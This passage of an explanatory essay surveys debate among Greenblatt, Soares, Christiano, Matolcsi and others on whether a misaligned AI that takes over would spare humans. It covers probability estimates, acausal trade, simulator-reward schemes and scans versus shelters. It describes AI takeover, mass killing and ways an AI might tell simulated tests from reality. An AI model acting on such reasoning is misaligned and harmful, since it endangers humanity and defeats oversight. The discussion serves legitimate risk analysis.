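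He says, for example, that he might pay $5 to give all fish what they want, but not if he could instead spend it on helping them grow into creatures that understood friendship. He doubts that most people's concern for weaker beings is free of this urge to improve them. In the book's supplement, he and Yudkowsky add that people who want to preserve nature might still anaesthetise animals that insect larvae were eating alive, if they let the larvae exist at all.

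The AI might not need real humans. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes observes that a plush toy can partly satisfy someone's wish for a pet, and expects an AI to find a substitute for people that needs similarly few resources. That seems most likely if the AI wants something that looks or behaves like a human. A substitute would not satisfy an AI that wanted to respect the wishes of the people who already existed.

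Respecting people's wishes is also complicated. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* describes an AI that grants every wish within a small budget, until someone wishes for humanity's destruction. A more careful AI might separate people so they couldn't harm each other, and then let most of them ruin their own lives with badly chosen wishes. An AI that counted nearly all animals as people might build a paradise for nematodes, the tiny worms that outnumber every other kind of animal. Soares also asks what an AI should do for a baby, who can't say whether it wants to grow up.

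Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish between an AI that has only some human values and one that has all of them but gives them little weight. People tend to picture the second kind, which would set aside a small corner of the universe and run it well. The first kind could be disastrous even if it had nearly all human values. For example, an AI that shared every human value except the love of novelty might repeat the same perfect day forever.

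Christiano thinks this makes kindness sound harder than it is. If ordinary people tried to help some creatures and the creatures hated it, they would try something else. They could avoid murdering the creatures without a complete theory of what the creatures ought to want. Soares replies that people can approve of every step and still reach an outcome they would have rejected at the start, as teenagers might if they could commit permanently to their current philosophy.

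Both points seem right, but they concern different outcomes. Soares gives good reasons to doubt that an AI that cared slightly about people would create a wonderful future. Many of his examples still begin with an AI keeping people alive, so they are weaker evidence that everyone would die. Soares partly accepted this during the exchange and moved somewhat towards expecting that an AI would keep existing people and change them, which he now gives a chance of at least 1 in 1,000. He was also somewhat persuaded that it could be misleading not to mention that an AI might store people's brain states and run them later. Christiano called this an important distinction if the AI would give up only a trillionth of its resources. If it would give up a billionth, he doesn't think people have to die at all.

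Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, has a different reason to expect kindness wouldn't last. He thinks a mind that understood the world much better might no longer use ideas such as "existing", "weak" or "preference", just as most modern people no longer organize their lives around the gods their ancestors worshipped. It might then see no reason to favour the people who happened to be alive over others it could create. He suspects he would reach this view himself if he thought long enough.

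Christiano and Greenblatt both doubt that humanity, after long reflection, would let anyone die who wanted to live. Greenblatt might be willing to end existing copies of himself to free resources for something better, but he thinks he would still want to keep alive anyone who didn't want to die. He also expects many people and aliens to commit themselves to agreements before they finish thinking. Nobody has direct evidence about what a mind would value after thousands of years of reflection, so Habryka's worry is hard to confirm or dismiss.

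Some motives would lead an AI to keep people alive but make them wish they were dead. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, asked Christiano why an AI that gave a trillionth of its resources to kindness wouldn't give another trillionth to cruelty, such as enjoying its enemies' suffering. Dai thinks that, from a purely selfish point of view, he might prefer the AI to kill everyone. He also worries that people who hear of a 50% chance of death will imagine a small utopia otherwise.

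Christiano thinks spite is less likely in AIs than in people, because it wouldn't help an AI during training. If an AI learned to make threats, it would probably use them as a tactic rather than enjoy them. Dai suggests that spite might arise if developers trained many AIs to compete, or tried to teach them a sense of justice. An AI that wanted people to suffer would have a reason to keep them alive, and this would count as a success in a forecast based only on survival.

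### Greenblatt's guesses

Greenblatt puts numbers on these questions in his notes for Redwood Research. Assuming that misaligned AIs take over, he gives about an 85% chance that they have at least a small motive to keep people alive, whether from caring or because others would compensate them. He also gives about a 20% chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough, for instance because the AI was impatient. The chance that a small motive exists and is enough is therefore:

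85% × 80% = 68%

He rounds this to 70%. He then allows a 30% chance that the AI cares much more, enough to give up over a thousandth of its resources, and notes that it might not want to expand quickly. These possibilities slightly raise the chance of survival. He arrives at the 25% in the first row of the table, and adds the other causes of death.

| Cause of death | Chance that many people die | Chance that everyone dies |
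|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% |
| An AI that actively wants to kill people or change them drastically | 8% | 4% |
| The takeover itself, if the expansion doesn't cause extinction | No separate figure, but 25% of people die on average | 5% |

The chances in the last column add up to a little under 25%, which he rounds up. If humanity survives, he expects about 35% of people to die on average. This adds roughly another 25 percentage points, so he expects about half of all people to die.

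These are guesses, and Greenblatt presents them that way. No experiment or historical record supports the 85%. With 50% instead, the chance that a small motive exists and is enough would drop to 40%. A commenter suggests that nobody knows enough to put a number on any of this. Another critic points out that sparing people would take few resources, which makes a weak motive more likely to be enough but doesn't make an AI more likely to have one. The AI could also have a vast number of other minor aims competing for the same small share of its resources.

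His estimates have changed repeatedly. In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, he gave a 50% chance that an AI takeover would kill more than 99% of people, and a two-thirds chance that it would kill everyone if it did. When someone asked why the first figure was so high, he lowered it to about a third and added, "Shrug." He later edited his comment to give a 20% chance that more than 99% of people would die and a 40% chance that more than half would.

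He became less hopeful after more discussion of his notes. He had put the chance that an AI would be kind enough to want people alive at roughly 50%. He now sees about a 35% chance that it would care enough to give up more than a ten-billionth of its resources. A ten-billionth would cover a delay of about six and a half months, which by the first table's estimates is enough for shelters but not for an intact Earth. If a small motive is enough 80% of the time, kindness alone would save people from the expansion in about 28% of takeovers. Most of his remaining optimism therefore depends on others compensating the AI.

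He also raised the chance that industrial expansion kills more than half of humanity, or does something about as bad to them, to about 35%. He now puts the chance of something effectively like extinction at about 25%. If that 25% replaces his earlier 15% for extinction from industrial expansion and his other figures stay the same, the total chance of extinction after a takeover rises to about a third.

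Yudkowsky and Soares would put the risk far higher. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, another page of their book's supplement, they call it overwhelmingly more likely that AI kills everyone. They add that the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* doesn't express complete certainty, and compare the title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison, even though a brilliant doctor might save the friend's life and leave them paralysed.

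## What an AI acting on trade would provide

An AI that cared nothing for people might still keep them alive if somebody else gave it something in return. When a commenter asked Greenblatt why he expected an AI to spare people, he guessed that 60% of his expectation came from trade and 40% from AIs caring about people for their own sake. He later gave a 75% chance that trade would make it worthwhile for an AI to give up more than a ten-billionth of its resources for people. He assumed that the AI would take such trades seriously and that nobody would offer it more for something else.

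An AI acting on trade provides what its buyers want, which may not be what people want. A buyer who collected unusual minds would be satisfied with brain scans, while one who respected people's wishes would offer the AI more to keep them in their bodies.

### Who might pay

The people alive at the takeover are poor candidates for buying humanity's survival from the AI. In an essay on decision theory, Soares considers people who hold an AI captive and offer to release it in return for half the universe. The AI gains by keeping such a promise only if they would have refused to release an AI that was going to break it. They would have to understand its mind well enough to detect deceit, and he thinks people who could do that could build an AI with the right goals instead. Once the AI has won, they have nothing left to offer, which leaves three other kinds of buyer.

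| Buyer | What it buys | How it checks delivery | When the AI has to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aliens the AI meets later | Living people or scans | It inspects them | Before people and their brains are gone, long before any sale |
| Distant civilizations it never meets | Good treatment of people here | It predicts what the AI does | Before the AI has any direct evidence of a buyer |
| Simulators | Good treatment of people inside a simulation | It watches | Before the AI can tell whether its world is real |

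The AI would probably have to wait a very long time to meet aliens. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024), David Matolcsi reasons that expanding civilizations are probably at least 100 million light years away, since otherwise one would already control the Earth. If the AI and its nearest neighbours set out towards each other now at almost the speed of light, they would meet in about 50 million years. Even an AI that discounted the future at only 0.0012% a year would consider anything it received that late worthless.

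Distant civilizations could reward an AI sooner, but they could never send it anything. They might be too far away for light to reach, or in another branch of the world. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, chance events keep splitting the world into branches that no longer affect each other, and humanity may have kept control of its AIs in some of them. An AI could deal with these civilizations only through acausal trade, in which parties who cannot communicate cooperate by each acting on a prediction of what the other would do. For example, suppose an AI wants only paperclips, wherever they are. A surviving human civilization could make some in its own territory if it predicted that this AI would spare the people within its reach.

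To trade, the AI has to work out who its partners might be before it kills anyone. Greenblatt thinks AIs, including those in *AI 2027*, would probably be capable of this before their industry made the Earth uninhabitable. He is less sure about takeovers that involve killing people from the start.

### Matolcsi's proposal

Simulators are the buyers in the most detailed offer anyone has written down. Matolcsi proposes that a future humanity pay AIs for sparing people, in these steps:

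1. Humanity succeeds in building a superintelligence that shares its goals, and settles a large part of the universe.
2. It uses a small fraction of its resources to simulate many societies that are about to build advanced AI. If a computer simulation isn't convincing enough, it uses real planets under a false sky.
3. In some of these, a misaligned AI takes over. It is clever enough to conquer its world, but not yet clever enough to discover that the world is a simulation.
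4. The simulators watch what it does. To earn the reward, it has to prevent anyone from building another dangerous AI and otherwise leave people unharmed. It also has to rewrite its own code so that it will never harm them, and will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It must do this before making itself much smarter.
5. If it complies, the simulators reveal themselves and give it ten planets in the real universe. If it harms people, or starts testing whether its world is real, the most it can expect is a computer to run on.

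An AI that takes over the real world can't tell that it isn't in one of these simulations. If it spares the Earth, it loses one planet if its world is real and gains ten if it is simulated. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible should therefore comply if:

10 × chance of being simulated > 1 × chance of being real

This holds whenever the chance of being simulated is above one in eleven. If the AI is in the real world, it will probably realize this as it expands, but by then it will have already bound itself to leave people alone.

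The AI would lose far more than one planet, because a year's delay puts about three galaxies out of reach. Matolcsi acknowledges this and suggests finding out how much each simulated AI expects to lose, then giving it considerably more. He estimates that a year's delay would lose the AI at most a hundred-millionth of what it could reach, allowing for aliens who might take territory first. If such aliens surrounded the Earth and set out at the same time, the loss would be about three times that. He thinks enough people care about their families to raise a ten-millionth of humanity's resources for this compensation.

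His prices favour living people over uploads. He would pay:

- ten planets for leaving people alone on Earth, less a deduction in proportion to how many the AI killed while taking over;
- two planets for permanently leaving some human population alive and free;
- two planets for killing everyone but running uploads of them, if the uploads have experiences like those of living people;
- ten more planets for improving the Earth in ways that its inhabitants don't really mind and that he would approve of.

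He admits that the number ten is made up, but the ratios matter. Suppose the ten-planet reward stands for a reward scaled up to make up for delays. By the estimates used earlier, preserving the Earth takes 180 trillionths of the AI's resources, and housing a small free settlement takes almost nothing. The AI would then preserve the Earth only if the full reward were worth more than about 225 trillionths. If the reward were worth less, the AI would do best to keep the settlement and let everyone else die. Simulators could prevent this by rewarding the AI for each survivor.

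Matolcsi thinks humanity could get much more from an AI that wanted only to survive or to finish a limited task. If the AI handed power to a successor that shared human goals, the simulators would guarantee the AI's survival. If it only spared the Earth, they would let it survive with 50% probability, and with at most 25% if it did neither. He concedes that the AI might instead conquer the universe, simulate its own early life many times and let all the copies succeed.

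### Would the AI believe the offer?

Soares argues that an AI could tell when it had reached the real world because it would find far more computing power there than any human simulation could contain. It might also make brilliant stock trades and see whether prices responded as they would with real people on the other side. Matolcsi agrees that people today couldn't fool it, but replies that their descendants would have whole galaxies to work with and that the AI wouldn't know what kinds of computer existed outside its world.

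Even an AI that suspected it was in a simulation would have to guess what the simulators wanted. Soares sees no particular reason why they would reward an AI for kindness to humans rather than for skill at achieving its own goals or for filling the universe with corkscrews. Matolcsi replies that descendants of humans would have an unusually good reason to simulate this moment in history. He wrote his proposal partly so that an AI would find it and conclude that people like him exist.

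A commenter objected that an AI that had won could use the same trick. It could run so many simulations in which AIs that ignored people did well that its younger self would no longer expect a reward for kindness. If humanity had only a small chance of winning, the AI could easily run more simulations than humanity could. Matolcsi answers that the reward takes more resources than the simulations. Some people would give up many planets to save the Earth, but an AI that valued every planet equally wouldn't give up more than one planet to get one back, so it would find it hard to outbid them.

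He also accepts that the number of simulations doesn't matter to an AI that simply maximizes expected paperclips, since a million simulations offering ten planets each are worth the same to it as one offering ten million. He would still run many of them, because a less sophisticated AI might consider only whether it was probably in a simulation. People in worlds where things went well would give up planets to save people in worlds where they didn't, so the plan doesn't rely on a trick, despite the title.

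Those people might decide not to keep Matolcsi's promise. One commenter compared it to a child's vow to spend any future fortune on comic books and action figures, which the adult would ignore. Matolcsi thinks an adult might well keep a promise to spend one hundred-millionth of a fortune that way. The commenter replied that people today hardly notice such a small share because they run out of good uses for money, but future people who could always turn more resources into more happiness would notice it. Someone else pointed out that the AI wouldn't know whether future people would keep the promise either, and that even a 50% chance could make sparing people worthwhile.

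That seems right if the reward is large enough, but some AIs would be impossible to trade with. An AI might dismiss the idea of simulators, as many shrewd people do. Another might want something so cruel that no decent person would give it ten planets. In that case, Matolcsi would try to negotiate a substitute. For example, an AI that loved fox-hunting might accept thirty planets of robot foxes that can't feel anything. Matolcsi also concedes that the offer probably wouldn't prevent killings that helped an AI take over.

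### Why payments might fall short

In his essay, Soares says an AI might scan people's brains as it killed them and save the scans in case it later met aliens who wanted them. Friendly aliens might buy the scans and give the scanned people a small place to live. But he thinks humanity would then have lost everything and be relying on the competence and compassion of strangers.

He also doubts that anyone would make saving humans a priority in such trades. A civilization with resources to spare could instead trade for giant gold obelisks or the rescue of any of countless other species. Other AIs would also be making offers. A staple-making AI with two planets left might offer to cover both with paperclips if the paperclip-making AI covered one of its own planets with staples.

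Trading would itself use up resources, further reducing what the AI received. A friendly civilization creating happy lives and an AI making paperclips would each be most efficient in their own territory. If they valued only the total amounts of happiness and paperclips, they would have no reason to trade. They gain by trading only if the civilization particularly wants to save the people in the AI's territory, or values each additional galaxy it fills less than the last.

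Surviving humans would also have to find out what the AIs in other branches wanted. Soares notes that one might make paperclips and another obelisks, so the survivors would have to divide their resources among many possible goals. Matolcsi suggests simulating how people come to build misaligned AIs, then giving each kind resources in proportion to how often it appears. Soares replies that many more kinds of AI seem plausible than are ever built, so most of the resources would go to AIs that never took over anything. Another commenter thinks these mistakes would cancel out, because an AI wrongly attributed to one civilization would be one that another civilization had built. This works only if the guesses match the real mixture of AIs, and nobody knows how closely even a superintelligence could match it.

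The most damaging possibility is that humanity survives in hardly any branches. Soares warns that a 20% chance of success doesn't mean people succeed in 20% of branches, because the outcome may be almost settled already without people knowing which way. If humanity now needed 75 lucky coin flips to survive, it would do so in only one branch in 2⁷⁵, or about 4 × 10²². By Ord's count of the stars within reach, survivors who gave away everything could then compensate each victorious AI for fewer than three stars.

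Matolcsi and Greenblatt consider odds like these far too low. Random events help determine who is born, who falls ill and who works on AI safety. If Soares's own work reduces the risk by even one part in ten billion, then the events that led to his birth changed the risk by at least that much, which is far more than one part in 2⁷⁵. Soares agrees that 75 coin flips could change a great deal if they happened fifty years ago. He meant the number as the point at which survivors could no longer spare a star, and he thinks it more likely to apply to people who can already hear the AI's factories approaching. But survivors whose history diverged long ago would have many more lost populations to help.

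The next table shows what share of their resources survivors would have to give up to compensate the AI in every lost branch:

share survivors pay = share the AI loses × (lost branches ÷ surviving branches)

It uses the earlier estimates of 180, 10 and 1 trillionths for the AI's losses. It also assumes that the survivors know what each AI wants and face no rival bids, and that each AI values every galaxy equally.

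| Branches that survive | Intact Earth | Shelters for everyone | Scans of everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 1 part in 1.4 billion | 1 part in 25 billion | 1 part in 250 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 part in 5.6 million | 1 part in 100 million | 1 part in 1 billion |
| 1 in 10 billion | More than they have | A tenth | A hundredth |

The less likely humanity was to survive, the less its surviving branches can obtain for the others through trade. If one branch in five survives, Matolcsi's ten-millionth would be enough for an intact Earth more than a hundred times over. If one in a thousand does, it would be enough for shelters but not quite for an intact Earth. If only one in ten billion does, it wouldn't be enough even for scans.

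### Insurance between civilizations

Aliens could help if humanity's own branches can't. Greenblatt suggests that civilizations might in effect insure each other. Before any civilization knows how its AI will turn out, each would favour a policy under which those that succeed compensate the AIs that defeated the others for sparing them. This doesn't require an agreement in advance, only that the successful civilizations later work out what everyone would have agreed to and keep to it.

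He compares this to a ten-year-old with a one-in-ten chance of becoming fabulously rich. The child could promise a millionth of that fortune in exchange for excellent health insurance if the fortune never came. Soares answers that nobody would share an insurance pool with a lifelong smoker who already has a tumour the size of a grapefruit. Greenblatt replies that the smoker could have joined at ten, before starting to smoke.

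Soares has put rough numbers on this argument. If each successful civilization gave a millionth of its resources, one in a thousand succeeded, and the AI required a thousand times its losses to cover distance, fees and rival offers, the amount left for people would be:

1 millionth × 1 thousandth ÷ 1,000 = 1 trillionth

By the earlier estimates, that is enough to scan everyone or to shelter about a tenth of humanity, but keeping Earth intact would take 180 times as much.

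Soares has two main doubts about the insurance pool. The first is that if controlling AI is too hard for civilizations like humanity's, nearly all the pool's members will fail together. The second is that more competent civilizations could find better customers than humanity, which would be likely to bring them far more losses than payments. Greenblatt thinks that even in the worst tenth of cases, more than one in a thousand of the civilizations that now look about as competent as humanity would keep control of their AIs. That would be enough for small payments, but the estimate is a guess about aliens nobody has observed.

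Both men accept that an AI might leave something for people. Soares thinks it probably wouldn't be more than people could expect from nearby aliens buying brain scans, or from a coalition of kind civilizations acting out of charity.

### Scans or living people

The critic of Greenblatt's view who questioned the value of consent expects an AI acting on trade to prefer scans. The AI would have to decide without knowing whether aliens exist, what they want, or whether acausal trade works. If it stored a scan, it could still sell it to a curious zookeeper, run it for a kind civilization, or later rebuild people's bodies and even their solar system. More potential buyers could also mean higher bids, and some might prefer an untouched record of humanity to a population that had spent millions of years in shelters. The AI would lose only those buyers who insisted on people whose lives had never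 been interrupted, which the critic thinks is a strangely specific thing to want.

Greenblatt would be surprised if the highest bidder wanted something most people consider about as bad as death. A buyer who cares about people has reason to care about what they want, and keeping them in their bodies takes few extra resources. The critic replies that aliens could want almost anything. They might keep people in a pleasant zoo designed partly for other purposes, or respect human choices about as much as people respect a tree's.

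The argument for scans is strongest for aliens the AI meets, because they are the only trading partners who can take a scan home. A distant civilization can never receive one, and simulators already have a complete record of the people they are simulating. Both would be trading to influence how the AI treats people, so they might offer it something to run uploads, as Matolcsi would, but they gain nothing from scans that are never run.

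Buyers who want more human lives might not pay the AI. Soares asks why a distant civilization wouldn't create some of the lost people itself. One of Matolcsi's commenters would rather simulate the early Earth at home than give planets to an AI. Creating people themselves appeals most to buyers who think a good enough copy is as valuable as the original. Buyers who think survival requires the same living body would have to pay the AI to spare people. Matolcsi's motive is similar, since he doesn't want his friends and their children to be killed.

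Suppose there are two possible buyers. A collector, whom the AI has a 30% chance of meeting, would pay 40 trillionths of the AI's reachable resources for scans of everyone and nothing for living people. A rescuer would pay 100 trillionths if the AI kept everyone alive in shelters, or 20 if it scanned them and ran the uploads. Scanning takes one trillionth and sheltering takes ten. If the rescuer has a 10% chance of existing, the AI can expect:

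scans: (30% × 40) + (10% × 20) − 1 = 13

shelters: (10% × 100) − 10 = 0

The AI could also shelter people and scan each of them when they died of old age. By then its industry would be so large that scanning would use almost none of its resources. If the collector paid full price for these later scans, the AI could be paid both for sheltering people and for scanning them.

| Chance that the rescuer exists | Scans now | Shelters | Shelters, with scans at death |
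|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12 | −5 | 7 |
| 10% | 13 | 0 | 12 |
| 20% | 15 | 10 | 22 |
| 30% | 17 | 20 | 32 |

If the AI must choose between scanning people and sheltering them, scanning is better unless the chance that the rescuer exists is above about 26%. If it can also scan people after sheltering them, it should shelter them once that chance is above about 11%. The critic is right that scans keep many options open, but so do living people, because the AI can still scan them later. A collector who wanted people exactly as they were at the takeover would offer less for scans made after decades in a shelter, and a rescuer might object to scanning anyone who had refused.

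These amounts and odds are invented, and small changes to them can reverse the result. An impatient AI would ignore a collector 50 million years away, so it would favour shelters if the rescuer rewarded it promptly. If surviving civilizations could offer only five trillionths for living people, the AI would lose more from shelters than it gained, and it would keep scans or nothing.

An AI that scanned people only to sell them would have no reason to run the scans if nobody bought them. If there is a 30% chance that a collector exists and an independent 10% chance that a rescuer does, there is a 63% chance that neither exists and everyone stays in storage permanently.
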